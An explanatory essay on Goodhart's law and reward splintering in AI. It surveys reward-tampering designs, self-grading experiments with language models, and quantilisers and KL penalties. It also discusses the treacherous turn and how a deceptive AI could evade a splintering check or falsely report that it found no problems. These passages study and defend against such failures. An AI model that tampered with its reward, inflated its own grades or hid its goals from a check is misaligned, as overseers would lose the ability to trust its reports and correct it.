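Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs under which an AI gains nothing by tampering. They draw the situation as a causal diagram with arrows from the AI's actions, through the world, to its reward. An AI can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward. A designer who removes every such path through the reward process has removed the incentive to tamper with it. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a path can exist without offering any gain.)

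They separate tampering with the reward function, the program that turns observations into a score, from tampering with its input. Rewriting the code that averages the detector readings would be reward-function tampering, and fitting filters would be input tampering.

Their example for the reward function is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct this by visiting the user, and it can also change the reward for each kind of object by stepping on certain tiles.

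| Design | What the agent optimises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Today's function, knowing that its later actions may follow another one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Today's function, as if it would guide all later actions | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
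| Direct learning | What the user wants, inferred from the user's input | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent that allows for later changes doesn't corrupt its reward function, but it protects the wrong one. The agent that ignores them accepts corrections but does nothing to prevent accidental damage to its reward function. Direct learning depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's input relates to what the user wants. Both learning designs can leave the agent with an incentive to get more information by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user.

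To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the detector example, an AI that has fixed the reading at "low" knows it did so. Its estimate of the probability that the true level in the air is low therefore stays at 50 per cent, and it earns no reward for the change. This works only if the reward function interprets the AI's beliefs correctly and at least some observations still carry information about the air.

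The need to interpret beliefs correctly brings back Armstrong's problem. Everitt and colleagues imagine a predictive model that stores 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and a new model that stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same when the model changes, it will encourage the opposite behaviour. They mention updating the reward function to match each new model, which is very close to finding a refactoring. So a remedy for causal Goodhart can depend on a remedy for splintering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that none of these designs helps to specify a good reward. An AI with incorruptible detectors could therefore still remove so much carbon dioxide that the plants die.

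### Experiments with tampering

Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart in 2017. Researchers have since built some.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models graded themselves in response to the same prompts, but an external measure of quality set the reward. Comparing the two isolates the causal link from the grade to the reward. On summaries, when the grade was the reward, the models' grades exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it wasn't, the gap was about 0.55. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, the models showed almost no inflation, or even slight underconfidence, when the grade didn't set the reward.

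Cutting the link therefore removed the reward for inflating grades, but it didn't make the grades accurate where quality was hard to judge. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades to serve their own goals, such as influencing whether people deploy them.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether tampering is harmless when an AI can gain only a little from it. In a simple game, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also earned reward for relieving simulated needs, such as a need to see something new. This extra reward could total at most 0.75 per episode, and a good solution to the game earned more than that on every layout Metoyer checked. Some agents also had an action that reset their needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering.

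Agents with the tampering action learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The best policies Metoyer found tampered once or twice and then reached the goal, and in a simplified version of the game, tampering added at most 0.048 to the best possible return. The reward therefore didn't favour giving up on the game, but the agents, which used a common learning algorithm called PPO, failed to learn policies like these. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the action hardly helped, with 3 of 20 runs succeeding, but with a penalty of 0.1, every run succeeded.

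These results come from one learning algorithm and two simple games, and Metoyer did most of the calculations about the best policies after the experiments. They still show a limit of the causal diagrams, which can show that there is no incentive to tamper but not how a particular learner will respond to a very small one. A designer who can't remove the incentive would do better to ensure that tampering leaves the learner clearly worse off than to rely on the gain being tiny.

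## Adversarial Goodhart: when another agent causes the failure

Manheim and Garrabrant call a teacher changing students' grades causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher works for a school that pays for good grades, the same change is adversarial Goodhart, because someone other than the regulator caused the failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant define the first three types by how the relation between U and V fails, and this type by who makes it fail. Armstrong defines reward splintering by what breaks, whoever or whatever brought about the change of model. The two classifications therefore cross, and there are examples of every combination:

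| Who causes the failure | No reward splinters | A reward splinters |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A noisy detector happens to read low | Surgeons learn to transplant hearts |
| The regulator | An AI picks the plan with the luckiest readings | An AI rewrites the detectors' software |
| Another agent | A contractor submits only the plans that suit it | People breed cobras to collect a bounty |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected to mixing statistical definitions with one about agents, since this makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap and that none is missing. Its author later accepted the mixture as probably the best anyone can do. In a reply to the post, Manheim goes further, arguing that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, there are only three mechanisms, and "adversarial" belongs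 on a separate list of what causes them.

### Other agents, hostile or not

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, tries to work out that second list. In three of the paper's five failure modes, an opponent exploits a victim's optimisation, feeds the victim false or filtered evidence, or takes control of the system the victim runs on. In the other two, which need no hostility, agents accidentally steer a system into a bad state together or get in each other's way despite having compatible goals.

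Overfishing is an example of accidental steering. Suppose three fleets fish in different regions, and everyone benefits as the total catch rises to 10 units, but above that the fish population collapses. If each fleet catches 3 units, the total is a safe 9. If each raises its catch to 4, the total is 12 and the population collapses, although each fleet could see only its own small increase. This is a change in regime, one of the two forms of extremal Goodhart, but no single optimiser caused it. It doesn't fit the definition of adversarial Goodhart, since the fleets may all want the same thing.

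An opponent can make regressional Goodhart worse without altering the measurements. In one of Manheim's models, the victim sees only a noisy measurement of each option, while the opponent also knows how noisy each measurement is. Suppose the victim has 100 options, each with a true value of 2 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest measurement will be about 4.5. The opponent then adds 100 worthless options whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest measurement among those will be about 12.5. The victim will almost certainly choose a worthless option. Shrinking the estimates would protect a victim who knew how noisy each measurement was, but only the opponent knows that.

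### A contractor who filters the plans

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law is harder to follow, partly because the other agent's metric looks so strange. Suppose a government picks plans for cutting carbon dioxide by their measured cuts, and a contractor decides which plans to submit. For each plan, let V be the true cut, X the error in measuring it, and W the contractor's profit. All three are independent, with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative value just means below average. The government selects on

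U = V + X

and the contractor, knowing this, selects on

A = W × X

A is high both for profitable plans that score better than they should and for unprofitable plans that score worse than they should. Submitting the second kind does the contractor little harm, because the government will reject most of them.

By itself, A is useless as a guide to profit. Since W has a mean of 0 and is independent of X,

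cov(W, A) = E[W²X] − E[W]E[WX] = E[W²] × E[X] = 0

But among plans where X is above 1, the covariance equals their average X, about 1.5, and the correlation is about 0.96. The government can't see X, but selecting on U has a similar effect because plans with a high U tend to have a high X. Among plans with U above 2, the covariance is about 1.3 and the correlation about 0.87, so the government's own selection has made A a good guide to the contractor's profit.

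The covariance of A and W is zero only if X has a mean of 0. Manheim and Garrabrant say it is zero for a normal X with any mean μ, and Manheim repeats this in the later paper, but the covariance is actually μ × var(W). If the detectors overstated every cut by 1 unit on average, A and W would have a correlation of about 0.71 before the government did anything. Manheim calls the contractor's choice of metric purely parasitic, meaning that it is useless without the victim's selection, but this is also true only if X has a mean of 0.

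The next table gives the averages among the plans the government accepts, if it accepts every submitted plan with U above 2.

| Plans the contractor submits | Average V | Average W |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.32 | 0 |
| Those with A above 0 (half of them) | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| Those with A above 1 (about a tenth) | 1.01 | 1.25 |

In the second row, the contractor gains a lot and the government loses nothing. The filter removes plans where W and X have opposite signs, which leaves the distributions of V and X unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that weak selection is enough to hijack the government's choice, but the proxy still works as well as before. The proxy gets worse in the third row because the stricter filter favours plans with large errors. In Garrabrant's informal version, the agent's goal and the regulator's compete for the same resources, so any gain in W would tend to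 reduce V. This model leaves out that competition.

The reward doesn't splinter in either case. Every submitted plan was already possible, with the same features, and in the second row even the relation between U and V is unchanged. The stricter filter raises the average gap between U and V from 0.8 to 1.4. But a gap of 0.8 was already about as large as the ordinary variation in V, so U and V would have counted as two versions of one reward only by a very loose standard.

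Manheim and Garrabrant mention that the agent could get the same effect by changing the causal structure, and they doubt the difference matters to the dynamics. But it can matter for splintering. If the contractor bribed technicians to adjust the detectors whenever a profitable plan was being tested, this would create new cases where the readings didn't match the air quality, for a reason the government had never considered. The government would then have to decide whether it was paying for good readings or clean air.

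The contractor could also lobby the government to choose a proxy that suits the contractor, as a commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out. Then U is a poor proxy from the start. Checking for splintering wouldn't reveal the problem, because a refactoring preserves whatever was wrong with the old reward.

### Bounties for dead cobras

So far the agent has had its own goal throughout. A regulator can also change the agent's goal, usually by paying for a high proxy value:

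W_new = W_old + U

The agent now wants U as well, and the resulting failures are called cobra effects. The name comes from a supposedly historical case in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect. The agent changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator didn't observe or assumed was constant, in this case cobra farming. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects from what already exists. For example, hunters might collect cobras from remote forests where the snakes had never endangered anyone. The authorities would get the dead cobras they paid for without making people much safer.

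Cobra farming splinters the reward. While all cobras were wild, "more dead cobras" and "fewer live cobras" were close to the same thing. Once the model includes farms, a farmer can produce more dead cobras by breeding more live ones. Hunting in remote forests is a less clear case. If the authorities always knew that some cobras live far from people, their model doesn't have to change, and the hunters are exploiting a known weakness in the proxy.

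The formula for the new goal also shows that the other agent isn't always easy to identify. An AI trained only to maximise U has no earlier goal, so W_old is 0 and W_new is simply U. Fitting filters over the carbon dioxide detectors is causal Goodhart if the regulator is the AI, but a cobra effect if the regulator is the AI's designers. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* ran into the same problem with wireheading. It suggested defining wireheading as adversarial Goodhart in which an agent finds it easier to deceive its principal than to do the job, then raised the question of whether this belonged with the case of the Fannie Mae executives, who inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings. If cases are classified by what fails, these two belong together, because in each a report no longer matches what it is supposed to describe.

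### Adversarial examples and the treacherous turn

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make an AI system give the wrong output. John_Maxwell, a LessWrong commenter, uses the term broadly, so a close-up of the sun counts if an adversary finds that a cat detector labels it a cat. His definition depends on the adversary's intention, so the mislabeling would be an ordinary error if someone had uploaded the same photograph by accident.

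Armstrong describes adversarial examples by their effect, which is to break the link between a formally defined feature and the concept behind it. If cats were the only orange things in the detector's training pictures, the close-up of the sun splinters its reward, much as a white cat did for the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs. The accidental upload would have had the same effect.

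Armstrong extends the idea to perverse instantiation, where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. He calls this a sort of adversarial example that the AI applies to itself. An AI that maximises smiling faces by producing statues has found an input that counts as a "smiling face" but isn't a "happy person", just as an attacker would. Armstrong sees little difference between an outsider finding that input and the AI finding it.

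It matters more in the treacherous turn, where an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough. Garrabrant treats this as adversarial Goodhart. V is the AI doing what people want forever, U is the AI doing what people want during training, when it can't take over, and W is whatever the AI wants to do with the universe. He gives the same analysis of an AI that predicts the future by weighing a huge number of computer programs as hypotheses. Here the other agent is a program inside the regulator's own search, which might predict well for a while so that the AI comes to rely on it, and later use its predictions to manipulate the world.

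The training reward splinters when the AI gains power. While the AI is too weak to deceive or coerce anyone, it gets people's approval mostly by doing what they want. Once it is powerful, it could get their approval through deception or coercion instead. *reward splintering for ai design* gives a milder example, in which an AI has to enforce the law. In training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. A powerful AI can influence the law, so it could make enforcement easier by getting laws repealed. Armstrong wants AIs to be especially cautious about splintering that their own policies cause.

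But an AI planning a treacherous turn is certain of its goal. It wanted W during training and still does. The reward its designers specified has splintered, and the AI may have foreseen this long before they did.

### Fooling the check for splintering

The same post has a method for detecting splintering, which shows what an adversary would have to do to get around it. The AI considers many candidate rewards r and gives each a weight

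f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

where d is the distance between r and the original reward R on the labelled training data, and c is the complexity of r. Simple candidates that fit the labels well therefore get the most weight. Next, let m(r) be the expected value of r if the AI does its best to maximise r. The measure of splintering is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term is the sum of what the AI could achieve by maximising each candidate separately. The second is the most it can achieve on their weighted mixture with a single policy. The difference is large when the candidates require very different policies. If it exceeds some threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

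Suppose there are two candidates, each with a weight of ½, and that a policy scores between 0 and 1 on each.

| Policy | Low readings | Clean air at the detectors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit filters over the detectors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean the air, leaving the detectors faulty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Do some cleaning and some repairs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Let a polluting firm move to where there are no detectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

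With only the first three policies, the measure is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which might well be enough to alert the AI. Then the firm offers to move. Both candidates give this policy a score of 1, so the mixture does too, and the measure falls to 1 − 1 = 0. The candidates still disagree about filters as much as before, and the carbon dioxide is still going into the atmosphere, but the AI has no reason to ask for advice because it has found a policy that satisfies both candidates.

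The firm only needed a state where the candidates agree and are all wrong. A third candidate, such as "low carbon dioxide everywhere", would have exposed the flaw in the offer, but the AI would have had to think of it first. An opponent who knows which candidates the AI is considering can look for something they all leave out.

A treacherous AI can escape the check in another way. The check compares a goal's scores with the training labels, so it gives the AI's goal W little weight. If W is about controlling the universe, every training episode scores close to zero on W, which fits the labels badly. An AI with that goal would still behave well in training if it expected good behaviour to get it more control later. Its behaviour would match the reward, but the check doesn't examine behaviour. Armstrong also has the AI run the check itself, and this AI would have a strong incentive to report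 no problems.

Even without these tricks, no such measure is likely to catch everything. The commenter who separated the two causes of splintering thought uncertainty measures in machine learning were great for suppressing failures but couldn't guarantee that an AI would foresee every bad situation. Armstrong answered that detection is a matter of degree. That answer is reasonable when bad situations arise at random, since a check that misses one state in a million will rarely matter, but it is much less reassuring when someone is looking for that state.

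Greater capability doesn't seem to prevent adversarial failures. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) points out that even superhuman game-playing systems like AlphaZero were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It warns that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance. A learned check for splintering would presumably have the same weakness as the system it was checking.

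### Secret proxies and simple ones

Garrabrant thought that people understood very little about how to avoid adversarial Goodhart, and he offered two remedies without much confidence in either.

The first is to keep the proxy secret. An employer might not tell employees how it evaluates them, and in the carbon dioxide example, the AI's designers could hide the detectors. A firm that doesn't know where they are can't move its emissions away from them. Similarly, the contractor in the Campbell model couldn't tell which plans the measurements overrated. Garrabrant doubted that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary. Less capable adversaries may get around it too, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct a machine learning model by querying it, as Manheim notes. Secrecy also doesn't help a regulator who wants to offer an incentive, such as a bounty on cobras, because people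 have to know about the incentive to respond to it.

The second remedy is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it very hard. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going to Mars, and runs a powerful search for a plan. An adversary inside the search process might propose building a superintelligence that gets them to Mars and also kills them. If the proxy is just to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan that also serves the adversary's goal may score worse than one that doesn't, because building a superintelligence probably takes longer than building a rocket directly.

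This depends on the baggage slowing the plan down. In the Campbell model it doesn't, since the contractor's profit is independent of both V and X, so optimising harder only helps the contractor. If the contractor submits only plans with A above 0 and the government accepts anything with U above 0, the accepted plans have an average profit of 0.40. This average rises to 0.74 with a threshold of 2 and approaches 0.80 as the threshold keeps rising.

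Where baggage does slow the plan, hard optimisation brings back extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant expected the fastest plan to kill the travellers anyway, through accelerations that humans can't survive and nanobots that don't turn off, and he stressed that he wasn't recommending it. The usual advice for extremal Goodhart is to settle for a proxy value that is high but not extreme. If the fastest trip takes one year, that might mean accepting any plan that takes three. The travellers are then more likely to survive the acceleration, but an adversary can use the extra two years for something else. Manheim similarly expects methods that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, to help prevent accidental overoptimisation but not to protect an AI from other agents that try to exploit it.

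## Remedies that limit optimisation

One can guard against extremal Goodhart by keeping the proxy and restricting the AI to states close to those where people have checked the proxy. The AI then doesn't have to work out what its reward should mean in other states.

Limiting optimisation can prevent failures that a check for splintering would miss. In the farming example, an AI that buys only fields like the ones on record stays below the nitrogen level at which the fungus appears, without needing any information about the fungus.

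### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, worked out one precise version of this advice in a paper she presented at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper describes an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from D.

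Let c = U − V be the hidden cost of an action, and suppose that it is never negative and averages k under D. The quantiliser takes each action in the top fraction 1/q times as often as D would, and never takes the others. Its expected hidden cost therefore can't exceed 1/q times the old average:

E[c] ≤ k / q

Suppose engineers are equally likely to propose any of 10,000 plans for cutting carbon dioxide. As before, the measured cuts average 5 ppm with a standard deviation of 2 ppm. The plan with the highest measured cut kills the plants, which is as bad as losing 1,000 ppm of cuts. The other plans do no hidden harm, so k is 0.1.

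| How the AI picks a plan | Average measured cut | Chance of killing the plants | Expected hidden cost | Cut minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 5.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 10% | 8.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 7.5 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10.3 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| The top plan | 12.7 | Certain | 1,000 | −987 |

The expected cost reaches the limit of k/q here because the top-ranked plan accounts for all of the hidden cost.

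According to *When to use quantilization*, the worst hidden harm that a strategy risks depends on the largest factor by which it makes any action more likely than D does. Among strategies that keep this factor under a given limit, Taylor's quantiliser gets the highest average U. An AI that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then takes the single best action has a much weaker guarantee, because that one action could cause all the hidden harm.

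The guarantee depends on hidden effects never being good. Suppose one of the engineers' plans has a hidden harm of 1,000 and another has a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden effect under D is then 0, but a quantiliser may keep the first plan and drop the second. According to *When to use quantilization*, only imitating D has any guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. If the possible losses are limited, it may be better to take the top plan.

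Quantilisation's guarantee also weakens over sequences of decisions. An AI that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make some sequences 10 billion times as likely as they were under D, and a bound of 10 billion times k is too loose to be useful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to decisions over time, and its algorithm shows that this isn't qualitatively harder to compute than ordinary optimisation.

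### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models already use a related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to score well on a reward model that has learned from people's preferences, and they penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is

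KL(π, D) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / D(a))

If the AI maximises the average of U minus β times this penalty, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a)/β). This policy doesn't rule out any action, and it makes an action steadily more likely as its score rises.

A KL penalty doesn't put the quantiliser's cap on any single action. In the example with 10,000 plans, setting β to about 1.14 gives an average measured cut of 8.5 ppm, the same as picking from the top 10%. But the plan that kills the plants becomes about 180 times as likely as it was under D, compared with 10 times for the quantiliser, and the expected hidden cost is about 18 instead of 1. The KL divergence doesn't reveal this. It is about 1.5 for the penalised AI and 2.3 for the quantiliser, so by this measure the more dangerous AI has stayed closer to the trusted plans. (Heavy-tailed error makes the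 problem worse.)

Early stopping is simpler. Developers train on the proxy for a while and stop before the target starts to fall, which requires some idea of when that will happen. The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, with their fixed "gold" model, gave the first detailed picture. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the AI generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the change in gold score followed the curve

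V = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

V = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the size of a penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. But fitting α and β requires measuring the gold score, so the curves don't show where to stop in a new system whose target nobody has measured.

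Gao and colleagues related their curves to the four types. They attributed the gap between the rise in the proxy score and the initial rise in the gold score to regressional Goodhart. They attributed the β term, which makes the gold score fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they didn't expect adversarial Goodhart from such weak models. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments didn't separate the types.

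They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so in their set-up it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### A Goodhart effect in a fixed world

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied early stopping where they knew both the true reward and the proxy exactly. They generated many small Markov decision processes, which are sets of states and actions with fixed probabilities for where each action leads. Some were grids, others were trees, and others had random connections. For each process they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies. They computed the policies an AI would follow as it optimised each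 proxy increasingly hard.

In 19.3% of the experiments, which used small artificial worlds with random rewards, the true reward rose and then fell. The effect is therefore common even when no one designs a world to produce it, but this figure is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

The explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides. If an AI increases the proxy as fast as possible, its policy moves through this shape in a straight line until it reaches a side, and then has to turn and move along it.

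Suppose there are only two frequencies, x and y, measured relative to the starting policy, and the possible policies satisfy x + y ≤ 4 and y ≥ −2. The proxy is U = x and the target is V = 0.5x + 0.87y, so their directions are 60° apart. The AI first moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0), which raises V from 0 to 2. It has then reached the side x + y = 4, where it can increase x further only by reducing y. Moving along that side to (6, −2) raises U from 4 to 6 but lowers V from 2 to about 1.3. If the two rewards were only 30° apart, with V = 0.87x + 0.5y, the same move would raise V from 3.5 to 4.2.

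This leads to a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the target is at most θ. The AI should stop when its next step would raise the proxy by less, per unit of distance, than sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example that length is 1, and the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance at first and by 0.71 along the side. If θ is 60°, the threshold is 0.87 and the AI stops at (4, 0), just before V falls. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and the AI continues along the side.

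The rule prevented a fall in every experiment. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type, because it stops as soon as any target within the permitted angle might start to fall. If the target in the example had been V = 0.5x − 0.87y, which is also 60° from the proxy, moving along the side would have raised V from 2 to 4.7, and the rule would have given up more than half of that. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the target. If the developers underestimate θ, the rule can fail as badly as ordinary optimisation.

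Critics of the paper questioned whether developers could ever know θ. One argued that the usual cases of Goodhart's law involve a proxy that works in familiar conditions and then fails completely, rather than one that is slightly wrong everywhere. A member of the team agreed that the angle often wouldn't match how close two rewards seem, because it gives equal weight to all states and actions, including ones people rarely see. Rewards that seem almost identical in practice may therefore be far apart by this measure.

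These experiments are relevant to whether Goodhart's law and splintering are the same thing. The features, environments and probabilities that make up a world model in *Model splintering formalism* stay fixed in a Markov decision process. The method that computes the policies uses the full process from the beginning, so the AI learns nothing new about the world, but the target still falls.

The best reply relies on the continuum of model changes that Armstrong described on AXRP. The AI visits different states as it optimises, so one could let Q describe those states and say that Q has changed. But the proxy has a definite value in every state throughout, so a new model would reveal no ambiguity in it. Garrabrant's disc had already shown that this could happen, but it was a constructed example, whereas these drops occurred in almost a fifth of randomly generated cases.

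### Proxies that correlate under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers a designer who imagines some ordinary behaviour, represented by a base policy, and picks a proxy that fits the target under that behaviour. The proxy's correlation r with the target must be above 0 across the states and actions of the base policy. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when an AI that optimises such a proxy achieves a lower V than the base policy.

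In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Ordinary drivers who travel faster tend to have shorter journey times. The AI learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved quickly while the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

This definition is close to a formal version of extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't define reward splintering. It doesn't require a change of world model, and the correlation can be too weak for U and V to count as two versions of one reward, as with Garrabrant's disc.

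Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in V. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in the average proxy and target relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The χ² divergence is the average of π/D under the new policy, minus 1, where D now stands for how often the base policy reaches each state and takes each action. It is much more sensitive than KL to actions that have become far more likely. In the example with 10,000 plans, it is 9 for the quantiliser and roughly 15 for the AI with the KL penalty, so it ranks them in the right order.

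For a quantiliser making a single choice, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the proxy has a normal distribution, the theorem guarantees at least these changes in V:

| Correlation r | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.25 | −0.06 | −4.1 |
| 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.9 |
| 0.99 | +0.66 | +1.35 | +1.3 |

The figures in the table are worst cases. If U and V were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, picking from the top 1% by U would raise V by 2.1 standard deviations on average. The table shows that a correlation alone guarantees little about the results of strong optimisation.

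The theorem also explains why the usual penalty can fail over many steps. A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the base policy at every moment and still reach very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care where the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, an AI that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually let glucose levels go far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes over time, not only to its choice in each state.

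Their results include these values of the true reward, where higher is better. Each is the median of five training runs, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
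| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

(In RLHF, each answer counts as a single action, so the two ways of applying the penalty are the same. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which an AI could also exploit with enough optimisation.)

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings. In traffic and glucose control, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, it achieved only about 11%. The penalty kept the policy close to the base policy, and most of the good policies in that simulation were further away.

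*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. Robust optimisation means planning for the worst case within a set of possibilities, here the true rewards with the required correlation to the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derived a similar worst-case method for targets within a given angle of the proxy.

### How cautious should the AI be?

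Armstrong objects that nothing in the theory behind these methods sets the level of caution. A quantiliser with too large a fraction takes too many mediocre actions, and one with too small a fraction takes mostly harmful ones. *Explained simply quantilizers* leaves the percentage to the user's tolerance for risk, but the best choice also depends on how bad the hidden harm is. In the example with 10,000 plans, the best fraction is about 10% if killing the plants is as bad as losing 1,000 ppm of cuts. If it is a tenth as bad, the best fraction is about 1.4%, and if it is ten times worse, about 57%. A developer who doesn't know the size of the harm to within a factor of ten therefore has very little idea which fraction to use.

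The other methods have the same problem. A KL penalty needs a weight, the stopping rule needs θ, and the theorem about correlated proxies needs r, all of which depend on V. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty of each kind, which they found by measuring the true reward. However, their χ² penalties worked over a fairly wide range of weights, so a developer might not have to guess the weight exactly. Developers can also estimate r or θ by having experts judge a sample of cases, but the experts can only judge cases they understand.

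Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this ignorance justifies a firm limit on optimising general-purpose AI. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, they argue, because models have limited capacity, data is finite and the search for good parameters is imperfect. The objective also fails to capture everything the developers want. Under strong enough optimisation, the gap between the system's behaviour and the developers' intentions can make further training harmful. Developers can't locate this breaking point in advance because nobody can write V down, and a sufficiently capable system might resist correction past that point. The paper suggests stopping training early with a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity.

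The case for a margin is strong if the failure is irreversible, because developers then can't find the peak by going past it, as Gao and colleagues did. But if they can't locate the breaking point, they also can't tell how large the margin should be. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful regime a plausible default, because the error probably has a heavier tail than the goal. However, the theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, and uncertainty about how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. Their argument supports having a limit but doesn't show where to set it.

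Even a well-chosen limit can rule out good options, since some of the best are unfamiliar. A quantiliser never takes an action that has no probability under D, and the theorem about correlated proxies covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does. An AI limited in this way that learned from surgeons who worked before the first heart transplant would never perform one, however skilled it became. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a simpler example, in which an AI that can fly has to move a box across a room and stays on the ground because its training examples did. To avoid crippling the AI, the article discusses having it flag unfamiliar steps when a plan that contains them looks better in other ways. The loss hardly matters for moving a box, but in the pandemic simulation it was most of the possible improvement.

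*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* argues that distance from a baseline is the wrong thing to measure. It compares two conveyor belts. One carries sushi to a person who ordered it, and the AI should leave it alone. The other carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the AI should take it off and not put it back. A rule against moving too far from the baseline can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about sushi or vases. The post proposes that the AI learn from what usually happens in similar situations, and expects this AI to be far too conservative at first. For example, an AI surgeon that tried to keep everything typical might hurt its patients so that they were in as much pain as patients usually are after an operation.

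## Remedies that extend the reward to new situations

Armstrong's remedy for splintering is to let the AI enter unfamiliar situations after it works out what its reward could mean there. The AI generates several possible extensions of the reward and checks whether they would lead to different actions. If so, it asks people which extension they meant, acts cautiously, or chooses one by some rule.

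### Laser or acid?

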